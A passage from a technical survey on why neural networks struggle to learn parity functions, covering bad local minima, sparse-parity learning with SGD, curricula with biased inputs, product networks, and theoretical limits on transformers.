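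| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **total squared error** | | **18** | **14** |

The trapped network fits three points exactly. Its unit is off at the other two, so only the constant can change the output there. One of these outputs is too high by 3 and the other is too low by 3, so their effects on the constant cancel. To fit the point at −1, the unit would have to be active for inputs on the left instead, which would spoil the fit at 4 and 5. Świrszcz and colleagues prove that no small change lowers the error.

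Another example from Świrszcz and colleagues has six points and two ReLU units that could fit all of them exactly. At the bad solution, the network fits three points and misses the others by −2/3, 4/3 and −2/3. The paper calls this a local minimum because no nearby setting has lower error, but it lies on a flat region with a path to lower error. The constant can rise from −3 to −5/3 while the two units shift to compensate, leaving all six outputs unchanged. Beyond −5/3, the error falls. Gradient descent would still stop on the flat region, as it does on the flat parts of the XOR surface.

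Local minima were harder to find for sigmoid networks. Świrszcz and colleagues looked for one at finite weights in a network with two inputs and two hidden units, but training didn't get stuck on most of the datasets they tried. They eventually fixed the weights and used gradient descent to move ten data points in the plane until the gradient for the weights vanished. The loss curves upwards in every direction at those weights, so they are a true local minimum. The network classifies only four of the ten points correctly there, compared with eight at another setting of the weights.

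They also changed the four XOR points slightly, to (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) for one label and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) for the other. The table gives the share of random starts from which training succeeded on XOR and on this "flattened XOR":

| hidden units | training method | XOR, ReLU | flattened XOR, ReLU | XOR, sigmoid | flattened XOR, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | gradient descent | 23% | 16% | 90% | 62% |
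| 2 | Adam | 28% | 7% | 79% | 0% |
| 4 | gradient descent | 70% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | Adam | 68% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 7 | gradient descent | 89% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | Adam | 97% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

With four sigmoid units, gradient descent always solved the flattened problem and Adam almost never did. Both methods were minimizing the same loss, so the failures can't be due to the loss surface alone.

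These examples prove that traps exist in small networks, but none of them shows that parity training gets trapped with a few errors left. In the ten-point case, the network gets most of the answers wrong.

### Why extra width may not help

Adding hidden units is a common remedy for a stuck network, but *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) describes a case where no number of units is enough. Boursier and Flammarion train a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on three points, using squared error, very small starting weights and infinitely small steps.

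Their theorem covers a range of inputs and labels, including the inputs −0.99, 0 and 0.99 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU units can fit these points exactly, but training ends with the best-fitting straight line, which is flat at 0.7. With a cut-off at 0.5, the network is right on the outer two points and wrong on the middle one. The residuals are −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, which again add up to zero.

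Training gets there in three phases:

1. While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero everywhere, so all three labels push it upwards. Hidden units with positive output weights either turn towards one shared direction, in which they respond to all three points, or respond to none of them and never move again. Boursier and Flammarion call this early alignment.
2. The aligned units grow together. Because they are all active on all three points, they act like a single unit and can only produce a straight line on the data.
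3. The line settles at the least-squares fit. Units with negative output weights are still small, and making any of them larger would increase the loss.

The theorem requires the starting weights to be below a certain scale. That scale depends on the data but not on the number of hidden units, so the theorem holds even in the limit of infinite width. In an experiment with a similar dataset slightly outside the theorem's conditions, the network was still fitting the data with the straight line after two million steps.

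Boursier and Flammarion call the end point a spurious stationary point, which need not be a local minimum. In the case above, adding a unit with a small positive output weight that responded only to the right-hand point would lower the loss. The network started with units pointing in all directions, but early alignment removed those that could have done this. Earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach a perfect fit do not apply, because they assume smooth units or infinite data.

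The three labels closely resemble the negation of XOR, which is 1, 0, 1 when plotted against the number of 1s in the input. But the theorem does not cover XOR itself, where the network receives two separate bits and two of the four inputs contain a single 1. It also depends on small starting weights. It matters for parity mainly because it shows that a wide network can stop with one point wrong, even though that point is in the training data and the network has ample capacity to fit it.

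### How common are bad minima?

In large networks, minima with many errors may be extremely rare. Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially Vanishing Sub-Optimal Local Minima in Multilayer Neural Networks*, compared the amount of weight space around minima with many errors to the amount around perfect minima. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU or leaky ReLU units, squared error and N training examples. (A leaky ReLU has a different, usually small, slope for negative values instead of a slope of zero.)

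The possible settings of the hidden weights can be divided into regions. Within a region, each hidden unit keeps the same set of training examples on which its weighted sum is positive. A region's volume is the probability that random Gaussian weights fall inside it.

The proof uses the stationarity condition, which within a region becomes a system of linear equations in the N residuals, with one equation for each hidden weight. If there are more equations than residuals, normally the only solution is for every residual to be zero. Many examples can be wrong only if the pattern of positive and negative sums is unusually repetitive, and Soudry and Hoffer show that random weights almost never produce such a pattern.

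Their theorem compares regions containing minima with more than a fraction ε of the training examples wrong to regions containing minima with none wrong. With high probability, the ratio of the volumes is at most about e^(−γN log N), where γ = 0.23 × ε^(3/4) for ReLU units. It assumes that

- the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, while the labels can be anything
- N grows without limit, and ε stays fixed
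- the number of input values grows faster than √N but no faster than N
- the hidden layer has fewer than N units, but the network has somewhat more weights than examples.

The theorem does not rule out rare errors because it holds ε fixed. One wrong example is a fraction 1/N of the training set, which falls below any fixed ε as N grows. The bound also weakens as ε shrinks. For ReLU units, γ is about 0.04 when 10% of the examples are wrong and about 0.001 when 0.1% are wrong, and at ε = 0 the bound gives no information. Minima with a few errors could therefore be common without contradicting the theorem.

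Parity does not fit the other assumptions well either. Its inputs are bits, and in a set of 100,000 examples of 20-bit parity, each example has only 20 input values, far fewer than √N, which is about 316. Even where the theorem applies, a small volume does not guarantee that training avoids these minima, because gradient descent can reach a small region from a much larger one. Soudry and Hoffer present the result as a first step towards such a guarantee. The theorem also excludes minima where some unit's weighted sum is exactly zero on a training example, although their experiments suggest that training seldom ends at such points.

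In their own experiments on images with two labels, the training error reached 0% on two standard collections, MNIST and CIFAR, and 0.1% on ImageNet. The ImageNet training set had 1.28 million images, so roughly 1,300 were still misclassified. The error rate alone does not show whether more training would have corrected them.

### Which inputs stay wrong?

No study seems to have listed the inputs that a network still gets wrong when it has almost learned parity. *N-bit parity*, for example, does not list the inputs that networks got wrong in its unsuccessful runs.

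The closest evidence comes from experiments that test networks on every possible input. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) trained small transformers on the task described earlier, outputting the parity of every prefix of an 11-bit string. In 100 runs with the same 64 training examples, every network fitted all 64. On the other 1,984 strings, the networks got the parities of the first 8, 9, 10 and 11 bits right only 50.0% of the time, although they were almost completely confident. Runs with different random starts agreed on roughly 60% of these answers, so the errors depended partly on the random start. Gaussian elimination could have found the exact rule from the same 64 examples.

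When networks trained on 1,280 examples learned the task and then lost accuracy, they first made errors on the parities of the longest prefixes and still got the shorter ones right. Ma examined 160 runs after 150 passes and found that none was at a stationary point of the loss on strings outside the training set. The loss surface still curved downwards in some directions, including in the runs that had lost accuracy. This is evidence against the runs being trapped, though Ma did not run the same test on the training loss.

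Ma also lowered the learning rate in some runs once they had reached 80% accuracy. Of 84 such runs, 79 ended with high accuracy, compared with 59 of the 84 matching runs at a constant rate. At least some of the late errors therefore came from steps that were too large.

The companion paper by Ma contains a clue that some rare errors persist. One of its measures, which equals 1 for exact parity, uses the network's own answers on certain strings as reference values. These strings include the 32 whose last six bits are all 0. If the network gets one of those 32 wrong, a whole row of comparisons changes sign, and the measure drops to about 0.88 for that output.

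Ma looked at networks that were fully correct on more than 99% of the 2,048 strings, so at most 20 strings had an error. Averaged over the four longest parities, the measure ranged from 0.847 to 0.999, and each run stayed close to its own value as training continued. By definition, 20 wrong strings can lower the measure below about 0.96 only if at least one of them ends in six 0s. A run that stays near 0.85 must therefore keep getting such strings wrong. Ma does not report which strings they are or whether they were in the training set.

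## When do networks learn parity?

Ordinary networks do learn a hidden-subset parity when the subset is small. Gradient descent then has far fewer targets to tell apart, and the statistical-query bounds leave room for success in a realistic number of steps. With n = 50, the number of candidate subsets grows like this:

| k | subsets of k bits | times the row above | nᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | – | 2,500 |
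| 3 | 19,600 | 16 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 11.75 | 6,250,000 |

Each extra relevant bit multiplies the number of possible subsets by more than ten, but 230,300 is still far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁵ subsets of all sizes.

### Experiments with up to 30 bits

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen kinds of network on sparse parity, drawing fresh random examples at every step. Some had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units. Others were a single unit with a zigzag or sine-shaped response, or a product of k weighted sums. The experiments covered every combination of n = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three loss functions and three kinds of random starting weights. In every case, at least 5 of 25 runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates. Small transformers and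 networks with only k hidden units also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

In the theorems, success means accuracy of at least 1 − ε on random inputs. In the experiments, it meant no errors on 8,192 random inputs. That test covers nearly all possible inputs for n = 10, but fewer than one in 100,000 for n = 30, so it could easily miss a few misclassified inputs.

The number of steps grew as n^O(k), a power of n whose exponent is proportional to k, and the exponent was larger on larger problems. Trying subsets at random would also take about nᵏ attempts, but Barak and colleagues give two reasons to reject random search as the explanation for SGD's success. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any later one, yet none of a million runs finished far ahead of the rest. Runs that shared their starting weights but drew different examples also took similar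 times, so the starting weights largely determined how long training took.

### How the relevant bits stand out

The starting weights matter because the first gradient already favours the relevant bits slightly. Take a single ReLU unit whose n weights all equal 1, with bits written as +1 or −1. Let the loss be minus the average product of output and label. The gradient for weight i is then, apart from its sign, the average of

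label × xᵢ × (1 if the unit is active, 0 if not).

The label is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is one of them, multiplying by xᵢ cancels it and leaves the parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the result is the parity of k + 1 bits. The unit is active when more than half of the bits are +1, and this on/off pattern correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits. The difference between the two correlations is the Fourier gap. For n = 51, the sizes are:

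| k | gradient for a relevant bit | gradient for an irrelevant bit | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 49 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 16 |

Averaging over m examples leaves an error of roughly 1/√m in each component, so the gap becomes visible after several hundred examples for k = 2 and about a million for k = 4. In general, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1), apart from logarithmic factors.

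Barak and colleagues proved that SGD trains a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to an average loss of at most ε. The proof requires an even k, starting weights of +1 and −1, about 2ᵏ hidden units and batches of about nᵏ examples. In their experiments, training also succeeded with Gaussian starting weights and with one example per step, neither of which the theorem covers.

### Progress on the plateau

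With small batches, one training step provides almost no information about which bits are relevant, but the effects of many steps add up. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance rose steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it changed differently when they trained the network on noise.

A simplified network shows why accuracy lags so far behind. Its input bits are divided into k blocks, each containing one relevant bit, and its output is the product of k weighted sums, one per block. With the same loss as before, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. For a relevant weight, it is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If all weights start at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w^(k−1).

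For k = 3 the rate is w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t) at time t. Suppose each block has 1,000 bits. The 999 irrelevant bits in a block contribute a random sum of typical size 32, which at first is much larger than the relevant bit's contribution. Accuracy reaches 51% only when w is about 11, at t = 0.91. Once w exceeds 999, at about t = 0.999, the relevant bit outweighs all the others combined and the network is right on every input. The error therefore stays above 49% for about 91% of the training time. Barak and colleagues proved that this share approaches 100% as n grows, for any fixed k of at least 3.

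For k = 2 the rate is w, so growth is exponential from the start. The plateau therefore takes up a much smaller share of training, about a quarter with the same blocks of 1,000 bits. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a matching result for an ordinary ReLU network that learns the XOR of two hidden bits among n. Standard SGD on both layers needs about n examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas methods with fixed hidden units need about n².

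Glasgow's proof divides training into two phases. In the first phase, the network's outputs are close to zero, so the hidden units barely influence one another. Each unit's weights contain a small useful component, about 1/√n of their total size. In a unit with a positive output weight, this component responds when the two relevant bits differ. The component grows exponentially, which moves the network away from a saddle point near its starting weights.

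The second phase begins when the useful component dominates in enough units. A unit's output weight and its useful input weights speed up each other's growth, so the units where this component dominates outgrow the rest. Growth also evens out across the four combinations of the two relevant bits until the loss is small on all of them.

### How few examples are enough?

For general k, Barak and colleagues' theorem uses about n^(k+1) examples in total. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1). For n = 50 and k = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 125,000 examples instead of 312 million. If every weight's gradient on every example counts as one query, the total is about nᵏ queries, which matches the statistical-query lower bound.

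The network has about 2ᵏ hidden units or somewhat more. Each unit raises the weighted sum of its inputs to the power k. All weights start at +1 or −1, and the output weights stay fixed. At each step, training shrinks every hidden weight by a fraction η and then adds or subtracts η according to the sign of the gradient. It treats small gradient components as zero, which removes sampling noise on the irrelevant bits.

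About half of the units start out "good": their output weight equals the product of the signs of their k relevant weights. In the first step, the sizes of the weights change as follows:

- A relevant weight in a good unit goes from 1 to (1 − η) + η, so it stays at 1.
- A relevant weight in any other unit goes from 1 to (1 − η) − η, so it shrinks.
- An irrelevant weight goes from 1 to 1 − η.

With η = 0.05, an irrelevant weight falls to 0.6% of its starting size after 100 steps. Only the relevant weights of the good units remain, and together they compute the parity.

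Kou and colleagues tested the method on small problems, with ten runs each:

| n | k | hidden units | test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 99.7% |
| 16 | 3 | 48 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 128 | 96.9% |

In the last row, the networks misclassify about 32,600 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs on average. If their answers depended only on the four relevant bits, each run's error would be a multiple of 1/16, or 6.25%, because each pattern of those bits makes up 1/16 of the inputs. The error averaged 3.1% and varied little between runs, so irrelevant bits must still have affected some answers. The theorem guarantees a smaller error only for larger n, not for longer training.

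The method also requires more prior knowledge than ordinary training does, because whoever designs the network must know k, which determines how the hidden units respond.

### Width, data and luck

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, combined the resources that training can draw on into one bound. Let τ be the possible error in each component of the gradient. Keeping the error that small takes about 1/τ² examples. If

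(number of weights × number of steps) / (τ² × δ)

is at most half the number of k-bit subsets, then for at least one parity the weights follow a course that does not depend on the target at all, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the errors can be the worst possible within τ. A learner can escape the bound with more weights, more steps, more data, or a lucky start that has only a small chance δ.

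For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets. With a million weights, a million steps and gradients accurate to 1/1,000, δ is about 8 in a million. For n = 50 and k = 4, half the number of subsets is only 115,150. A network with 1,000 weights exceeds that after 116 steps, even with very inaccurate gradients.

A wider network can learn parity from less data because it is more likely to have hidden units that start with connections to all the relevant bits. Suppose that each hidden unit starts with connections to only s of the n bits, chosen at random. For n = 50, k = 3 and s = 10, the chance that a unit's ten bits include all three relevant ones is about 1 in 163, so a layer of 1,000 units should contain about six such units. Each of these has to find the relevant bits among 10 instead of 50. Its Fourier gap is about five times as large, and it needs about 1/25 as many examples.

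Edelman and colleagues confirmed the trade-off with 50 runs for each combination of width and training-set size. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. Width helped less with training time. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on fresh examples with n = 40 and k = 3, adding units eventually stopped making training faster.

Sparse starting weights build in the assumption that only a few inputs matter, which is often reasonable for problems other than parity too. Edelman and colleagues tested wide networks with sparse starting weights on 16 classification tasks with tabular data. In some cases, these networks did better than tuned random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

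### From memorising to the rule

When training reuses a small set of examples, a network can memorise them long before it finds the relevant bits. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) examined the internals of such networks in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. They trained networks of 1,000 ReLU units on 1,000 examples with n = 40 and k = 3, using weight decay, which penalises large weights. Training accuracy reached 100% early, but test accuracy stayed near 50% until much later, when it jumped to 100%.

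To see which units mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed as many as they could without changing any prediction, starting with the ones that had the smallest incoming weights. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large share of the units. Afterwards, six units were enough in three of the runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these few units began to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while those of most other units decayed. These few were largely different from the units that had been most active during memorisation.

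Six and eight match the sizes of known constructions for computing the parity of three bits. One uses 2³ = 8 units, each of which responds to one pattern of the relevant bits, and a more economical one uses six. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the networks found variants of these, but did not establish it. Their test set had only 100 inputs. If a network depended only on the three relevant bits, any error would affect at least 12.5% of inputs, and the test would almost certainly have caught it. But if small weights on the other 37 bits still affected the output, a network with a 1% error rate would have had a 37% chance of making no errors on the test.

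*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) makes the difference between finding a parity and representing it more precise. It measures a layer's "effective width", the smallest number of functions whose weighted sums come close to the output of every hidden unit. A thousand copies of the same unit have an effective width of 1.

A network needs only about k units to represent a known parity, as in the counting network. But for training to find the subset, the effective width times the number of fresh examples has to reach about n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. This figure comes from treating training as if it averaged gradients at fixed weights and assuming that the starting weights are not negative.

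Singh and colleagues tested the prediction with k = 3 and n = 5, 7, 9 and 11. They added up the effective width over all training steps until a run reached a given accuracy. The total grew roughly as n², as predicted. Some successful runs had a small effective width throughout, but they took longer.

At n = 10, networks with a larger effective width fit their training examples sooner. The shortest time to reach good test accuracy also fell at first, but it rose again beyond a certain width. Singh and colleagues suspect that the output weights then fit the examples so fast that little error remains to push the hidden units towards the relevant bits. This slowdown was smallest in runs with stronger weight decay. The experiments are small, since 11 bits have only 2,048 possible inputs, and the method gives only an upper limit on effective width.

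### Putting a hint into the data

All these results use uniformly random inputs, for which no single bit correlates with the label. Other input distributions can make the relevant bits much easier to find.

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) drew half of the inputs uniformly. In the other half, the relevant bits were all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits were random. The number of relevant bits, k, was odd, so the label in this half equals each relevant bit. Over the whole distribution, the label has a correlation of 1/2 with each relevant bit and 0 with each irrelevant bit.

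Daniely and Malach proved that, in this setting, the first step of gradient descent singles out the relevant bits in enough hidden units, and later steps combine these units into the parity. The network's size and the number of steps are polynomial in k. Because half of the inputs are uniform, the error on uniform inputs is at most twice the overall error, so the network also learns the original problem. The theorem requires k to be between 7 and a constant times the tenth root of n. If that constant were 1, the smallest allowed k, 7, would need about 282 million input bits.

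Generating such data requires already knowing which bits are relevant, which is what the network is supposed to learn. Biasing all the bits in the same way avoids this problem.

### Why biased bits help

Suppose that each bit is +1 with probability p, independently of the others. Its average is then μ = 2p − 1. The average of a product of independent bits is the product of their averages, which gives:

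- label: μᵏ
- label times a relevant bit, where that bit cancels: μ^(k−1)
- label times an irrelevant bit: μ^(k+1)

The difference between the last two is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1). For uniform bits μ = 0, so it vanishes whenever k is at least 2. For biased bits it does not:

| share of −1s | μ | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
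| 10% | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| 2.5% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

When the parity depends on k = 20 bits and 2.5% of the input bits equal −1, a few thousand examples are enough to identify the relevant bits by their correlations with the label, so the number of candidate subsets hardly matters.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* describes the same effect as a staircase. That 2023 paper measures each bit from its average, so that xᵢ = μ + zᵢ. For two relevant bits,

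x₁x₂ = μ² + μz₁ + μz₂ + z₁z₂.

The terms μz₁ and μz₂ each involve only one bit, so gradient descent can learn them first and then use them to learn the product. With uniform bits, μ = 0, so only the product remains.

### Few −1s first, then all inputs

Biased data reveals which bits matter, but an ordinary network trained only on biased data does not learn the full rule. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) found that such networks reached zero training loss but still made many errors on uniform inputs.

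In one setting, n = 100, k = 20 and 2.5% of the bits were −1. Almost 99% of the biased inputs then have at most two −1s among the relevant bits, while a uniform input has ten on average. The network has fitted the beginning of parity's alternating pattern, but the data don't determine how the pattern should continue.

Cornacchia and Mossel trained first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. This is a curriculum, a training schedule that puts easier examples first. They proved that with a suitable bias, SGD learns any parity of k bits, for even k, in a number of operations polynomial in the input length n, with an exponent that does not depend on k. Their experiments with 20 relevant bits out of 100, where there are about 5 × 10²⁰ candidate subsets, support the method.

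In the first stage, the trainer needs labels for inputs they choose, but doesn't need to know the subset. This stage also relies on the same rule holding for inputs with few −1s and inputs with many. Cornacchia and Mossel construct targets that break this assumption by switching from one parity to another when the number of +1s passes a threshold. They prove that, for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, noisy gradient descent fails to learn some target of this kind.

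An existing dataset may already contain some suitable inputs. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies data in which a small share of the inputs have few −1s and the rest are drawn uniformly at random. The trainer counts the −1s in each input and trains the network first on the inputs with few −1s, then on the whole dataset.

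When k is fixed at 6 or more and fewer than about one input in n⁴ is easy, training with the curriculum takes about n steps, while noisy SGD on the same data in random order takes at least about n². At n = 100, that threshold is one easy input in 100 million, so the theorem describes an enormous dataset.

Easy inputs were far more common in the experiments. With n = 100, k = 5 and an average of one −1 per easy input, the curriculum saved the most data when 1% of the inputs were easy. When half were easy, the curriculum made training take more steps. With a million examples, the network learned the parity even from uniform inputs alone. A million is a hundredth of n^(k−1), but this network had over a million weights and reused its examples. Edelman and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off between data, network size and training.

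### Networks that multiply

The second stage is unnecessary if the network can compute nothing except parities and their close relatives. Larue, Dufrène and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent*, use a unit with one weight per bit. With bits written as 0 and 1, its output is

½ × [1 − (1 − 2w₁x₁)(1 − 2w₂x₂) … (1 − 2wₙxₙ)].

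If wᵢ = 0, bit i has no effect. If wᵢ = 1, its factor is −1 whenever the bit is 1. Weights of 0 and 1 therefore give exactly the parity of the bits with weight 1.

When bit i is the only 1 in an input, all other factors equal 1, so the output is wᵢ. The label is 1 if the bit is relevant and 0 otherwise. On such inputs, squared error has a single minimum, and gradient descent moves each weight straight towards its correct value.

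Larue and colleagues set each bit to 1 independently with a small probability p, so an input need not contain exactly one 1. At the start of training, the useful part of the gradient for weight i is proportional to p(1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that bit i is the only 1. This chance is greatest at p = 1/n, where it is about 0.0037 for n = 100, compared with 10⁻³⁰ for uniform bits. Uniform bits are also independent, so independence alone does not solve the hidden-subset problem.

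Larue and colleagues proved that with p = 1/n, Gaussian starting weights and a small enough learning rate, the weights gather in a small interval around their correct values, and that this interval shrinks as n grows. The product has the right sign on every input if every relevant weight is above 1/2 and every irrelevant one is below it, so the weights need not be exact. With a cut-off at 1/2, the unit then meets the strictest standard of success, and n comparisons are enough to confirm this when the subset is known.

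The experiments went up to n = 100,000. Training was fastest when p was slightly above 2/n, and above about 7/n it made almost no progress within 25,000 steps. Larue and colleagues also compared their unit with an ordinary ReLU network at n = 16, testing both on all 65,536 inputs:

| | product unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| weights | 16 | about 300,000 |
| inputs with few 1s | all correct within 1,000 steps, after less than 2% of the table | near 50% until training had covered much of the table |
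| uniform inputs | learned more slowly | learned only after training had covered the whole table |

The product unit succeeds so quickly because, like Gaussian elimination, it assumes that the target is a parity. For most tasks nobody knows this in advance, but in error-correcting codes, which motivated the work, it is true by design. Each check is the parity of a small group of bits, and transmission errors are rare. Larue and colleagues give the example of a 5G code whose checks cover about ten bits each. Even if one bit in ten arrives wrong, a check contains only about one error on average, so the data is sparse enough without special selection.

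## Do transformers and language models still fail at parity?

Transformers can represent parity exactly, but it is hard to train one that also works on strings longer than those it was trained on. The task becomes much easier when the transformer writes down intermediate results, and a language model that can run code can use it to count the 1s.

### How a transformer processes a string

A transformer turns each bit into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the bit's position. The vectors pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads compute weighted averages of the vectors at different positions. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the vectors. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The answer comes from the final vector at one position, usually the last bit or an added marker. A language model produces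 one token (a word or part of a word) in this way, adds it to the text and runs the network again to produce the next.

Averaging measures the share of 1s in a string well, but in a long string each bit has little effect on the average. Flipping one of 1,000 equally weighted bits changes the average by only 0.001, yet it reverses the parity.

The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits whose flip would change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For parity, every flip changes the output, so the sensitivity is n on every input, the highest possible value. The majority function, which outputs 1 when more than half of the bits are 1, is sensitive only when the vote is nearly tied:

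| function | average sensitivity for 101 bits | growth with n |
|---|---|---|
| first bit | 1 | constant |
| majority | about 8 | √n |
| parity | 101 | n |

### Can a transformer represent parity?

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that one simplified kind of transformer cannot compute parity on long enough strings. This kind uses hard attention, in which each head copies the vector from the position with the highest score instead of averaging over positions. For any such transformer, we can fix a small share of the bits, say 10%, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, and that limit does not grow with the length of the string. The proof works one layer at a time, fixing bits that capture the heads' attention. In a long enough string, some remaining bit then has no effect on the output, so the transformer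 gives the same answer when that bit is flipped, even though the parity changes.

Real transformers use soft attention (the weighted averages described above), for which Hahn proved a weaker result. Flipping one bit changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. The outputs for odd and even strings therefore get closer as strings get longer, and the logarithmic loss approaches that of random guessing. This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, since a network that outputs 0.501 for every odd string and 0.499 for every even one is always right with a cut-off at 0.5.

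Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity correctly for strings of any length. The input starts with a marker at position 0, followed by the bits at positions 1, 2, 3, .... Let t be the number of 1s.

1. A head in the first layer gives every position equal weight, which yields t divided by the number of positions.
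2. The feedforward network compares this with each position's own number and marks position t.
3. The second layer has one head that favours odd positions and one that favours even positions. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

The string 10110 has three 1s, so the network marks position 3, and since three is odd, the parity is 1. With the construction's one free constant set to 1, the network outputs about 0.51 for this string and about 0.50004 for a 99-bit string with an odd number of 1s. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no errors.

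They also showed that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can restore the confidence by magnifying a tiny difference between two outputs into a large one. However, practical versions add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the confidence fade again on long strings.

The network's position vectors still depend on the length of the whole string, which is impractical. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence by using three layers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, then found a four-layer version that needs no layer normalisation and also works when each position can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. On long strings, its final value is 0 when the parity is 1 and at least a fixed positive number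 when the parity is 0, so the gap does not shrink as the strings get longer. Hahn's bound does not prevent this because the numbers in the position vectors grow with the position. One of them is the tenth power of the position, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000.

### Why one layer is not enough

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths, so two layers are the minimum. In one layer, each component of a head's output is a ratio of two weighted sums of the bits, so the final answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials. For n-bit inputs, a theorem by Daniel Kane limits the average sensitivity of such functions to about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas parity's average sensitivity is n.

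The theorem is about a single transformer with a fixed number of heads that has to handle inputs of every length. If the length is fixed, one layer can be enough. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that a layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. The proof writes the layer's decision as the sign of a polynomial. Multiplying this polynomial by the parity of k + 1 bits and summing over all inputs gives zero, but the sum would be positive if the polynomial's sign always matched the parity.

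This resembles the argument in *Perceptrons* that some intermediate unit must be connected to every bit. Both arguments are about limits on what a network can represent, so they don't explain why training fails when a solution exists.

### Solutions that small changes destroy

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train a transformer of the same size on parity, but it failed with every setting they used. To see why, they varied the weight in their hand-built solution that measures the share of 1s. The correct value is 1, and the loss oscillates rapidly as the weight moves away from it. At 1.02, for example, a count of 50 would register as 51 and the answer would be wrong.

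Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes parity on long strings has this kind of weakness. Suppose its answers are +1 or −1, and all its weights except the position vectors change by a tiny random amount. As the strings get longer, the mean squared change in the output is eventually at least close to 1, however small the change in the weights. For comparison, replacing every answer with 0 would give a mean squared change of exactly 1. The bound assumes that the network's vectors have many more components than it has layers, which is normal in practice. For transformers that compute majority or the first bit, the bound falls to zero as the strings get longer.

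This happens because each bit contributes less to the signal as the number of bits, n, grows. With fixed weights, layer normalisation has to amplify the signal more to compensate, and a small change in the weights disrupts that amplification.

The theorem has consequences for both training and longer strings:

- Weights that compute parity on long strings occupy a tiny part of weight space, so random starting weights almost never give a highly sensitive function.
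- A solution learned from short strings will fail on long enough ones unless its weights are exactly right.

According to Hahn and Rofin, recurrent networks such as LSTMs learned parity easily in earlier experiments and generalized to longer strings. Such a network only needs to remember one bit to compute parity. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers can fail to generalize to longer strings even on the first-bit function, but that multiplying the attention scores by log n fixes this. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that the same change in the first layer would not remove the difficulty with parity.

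The theorem applies in the limit of very long strings, so it does not give a length at which a particular network will fail. It covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It describes the loss surface, not the course of training, so by itself it does not prove that training fails.

Training can succeed on short strings of one fixed length. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on full parity for lengths from 4 to 30, using fresh random strings. The parity solutions became more fragile as the strings got longer, while the fragility of solutions for majority and the first bit hardly changed. In training curves averaged over 39 successful runs at 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly and the fragility jumped at the same moment. They discarded the runs that had not converged, so these experiments don't measure how often training succeeds.

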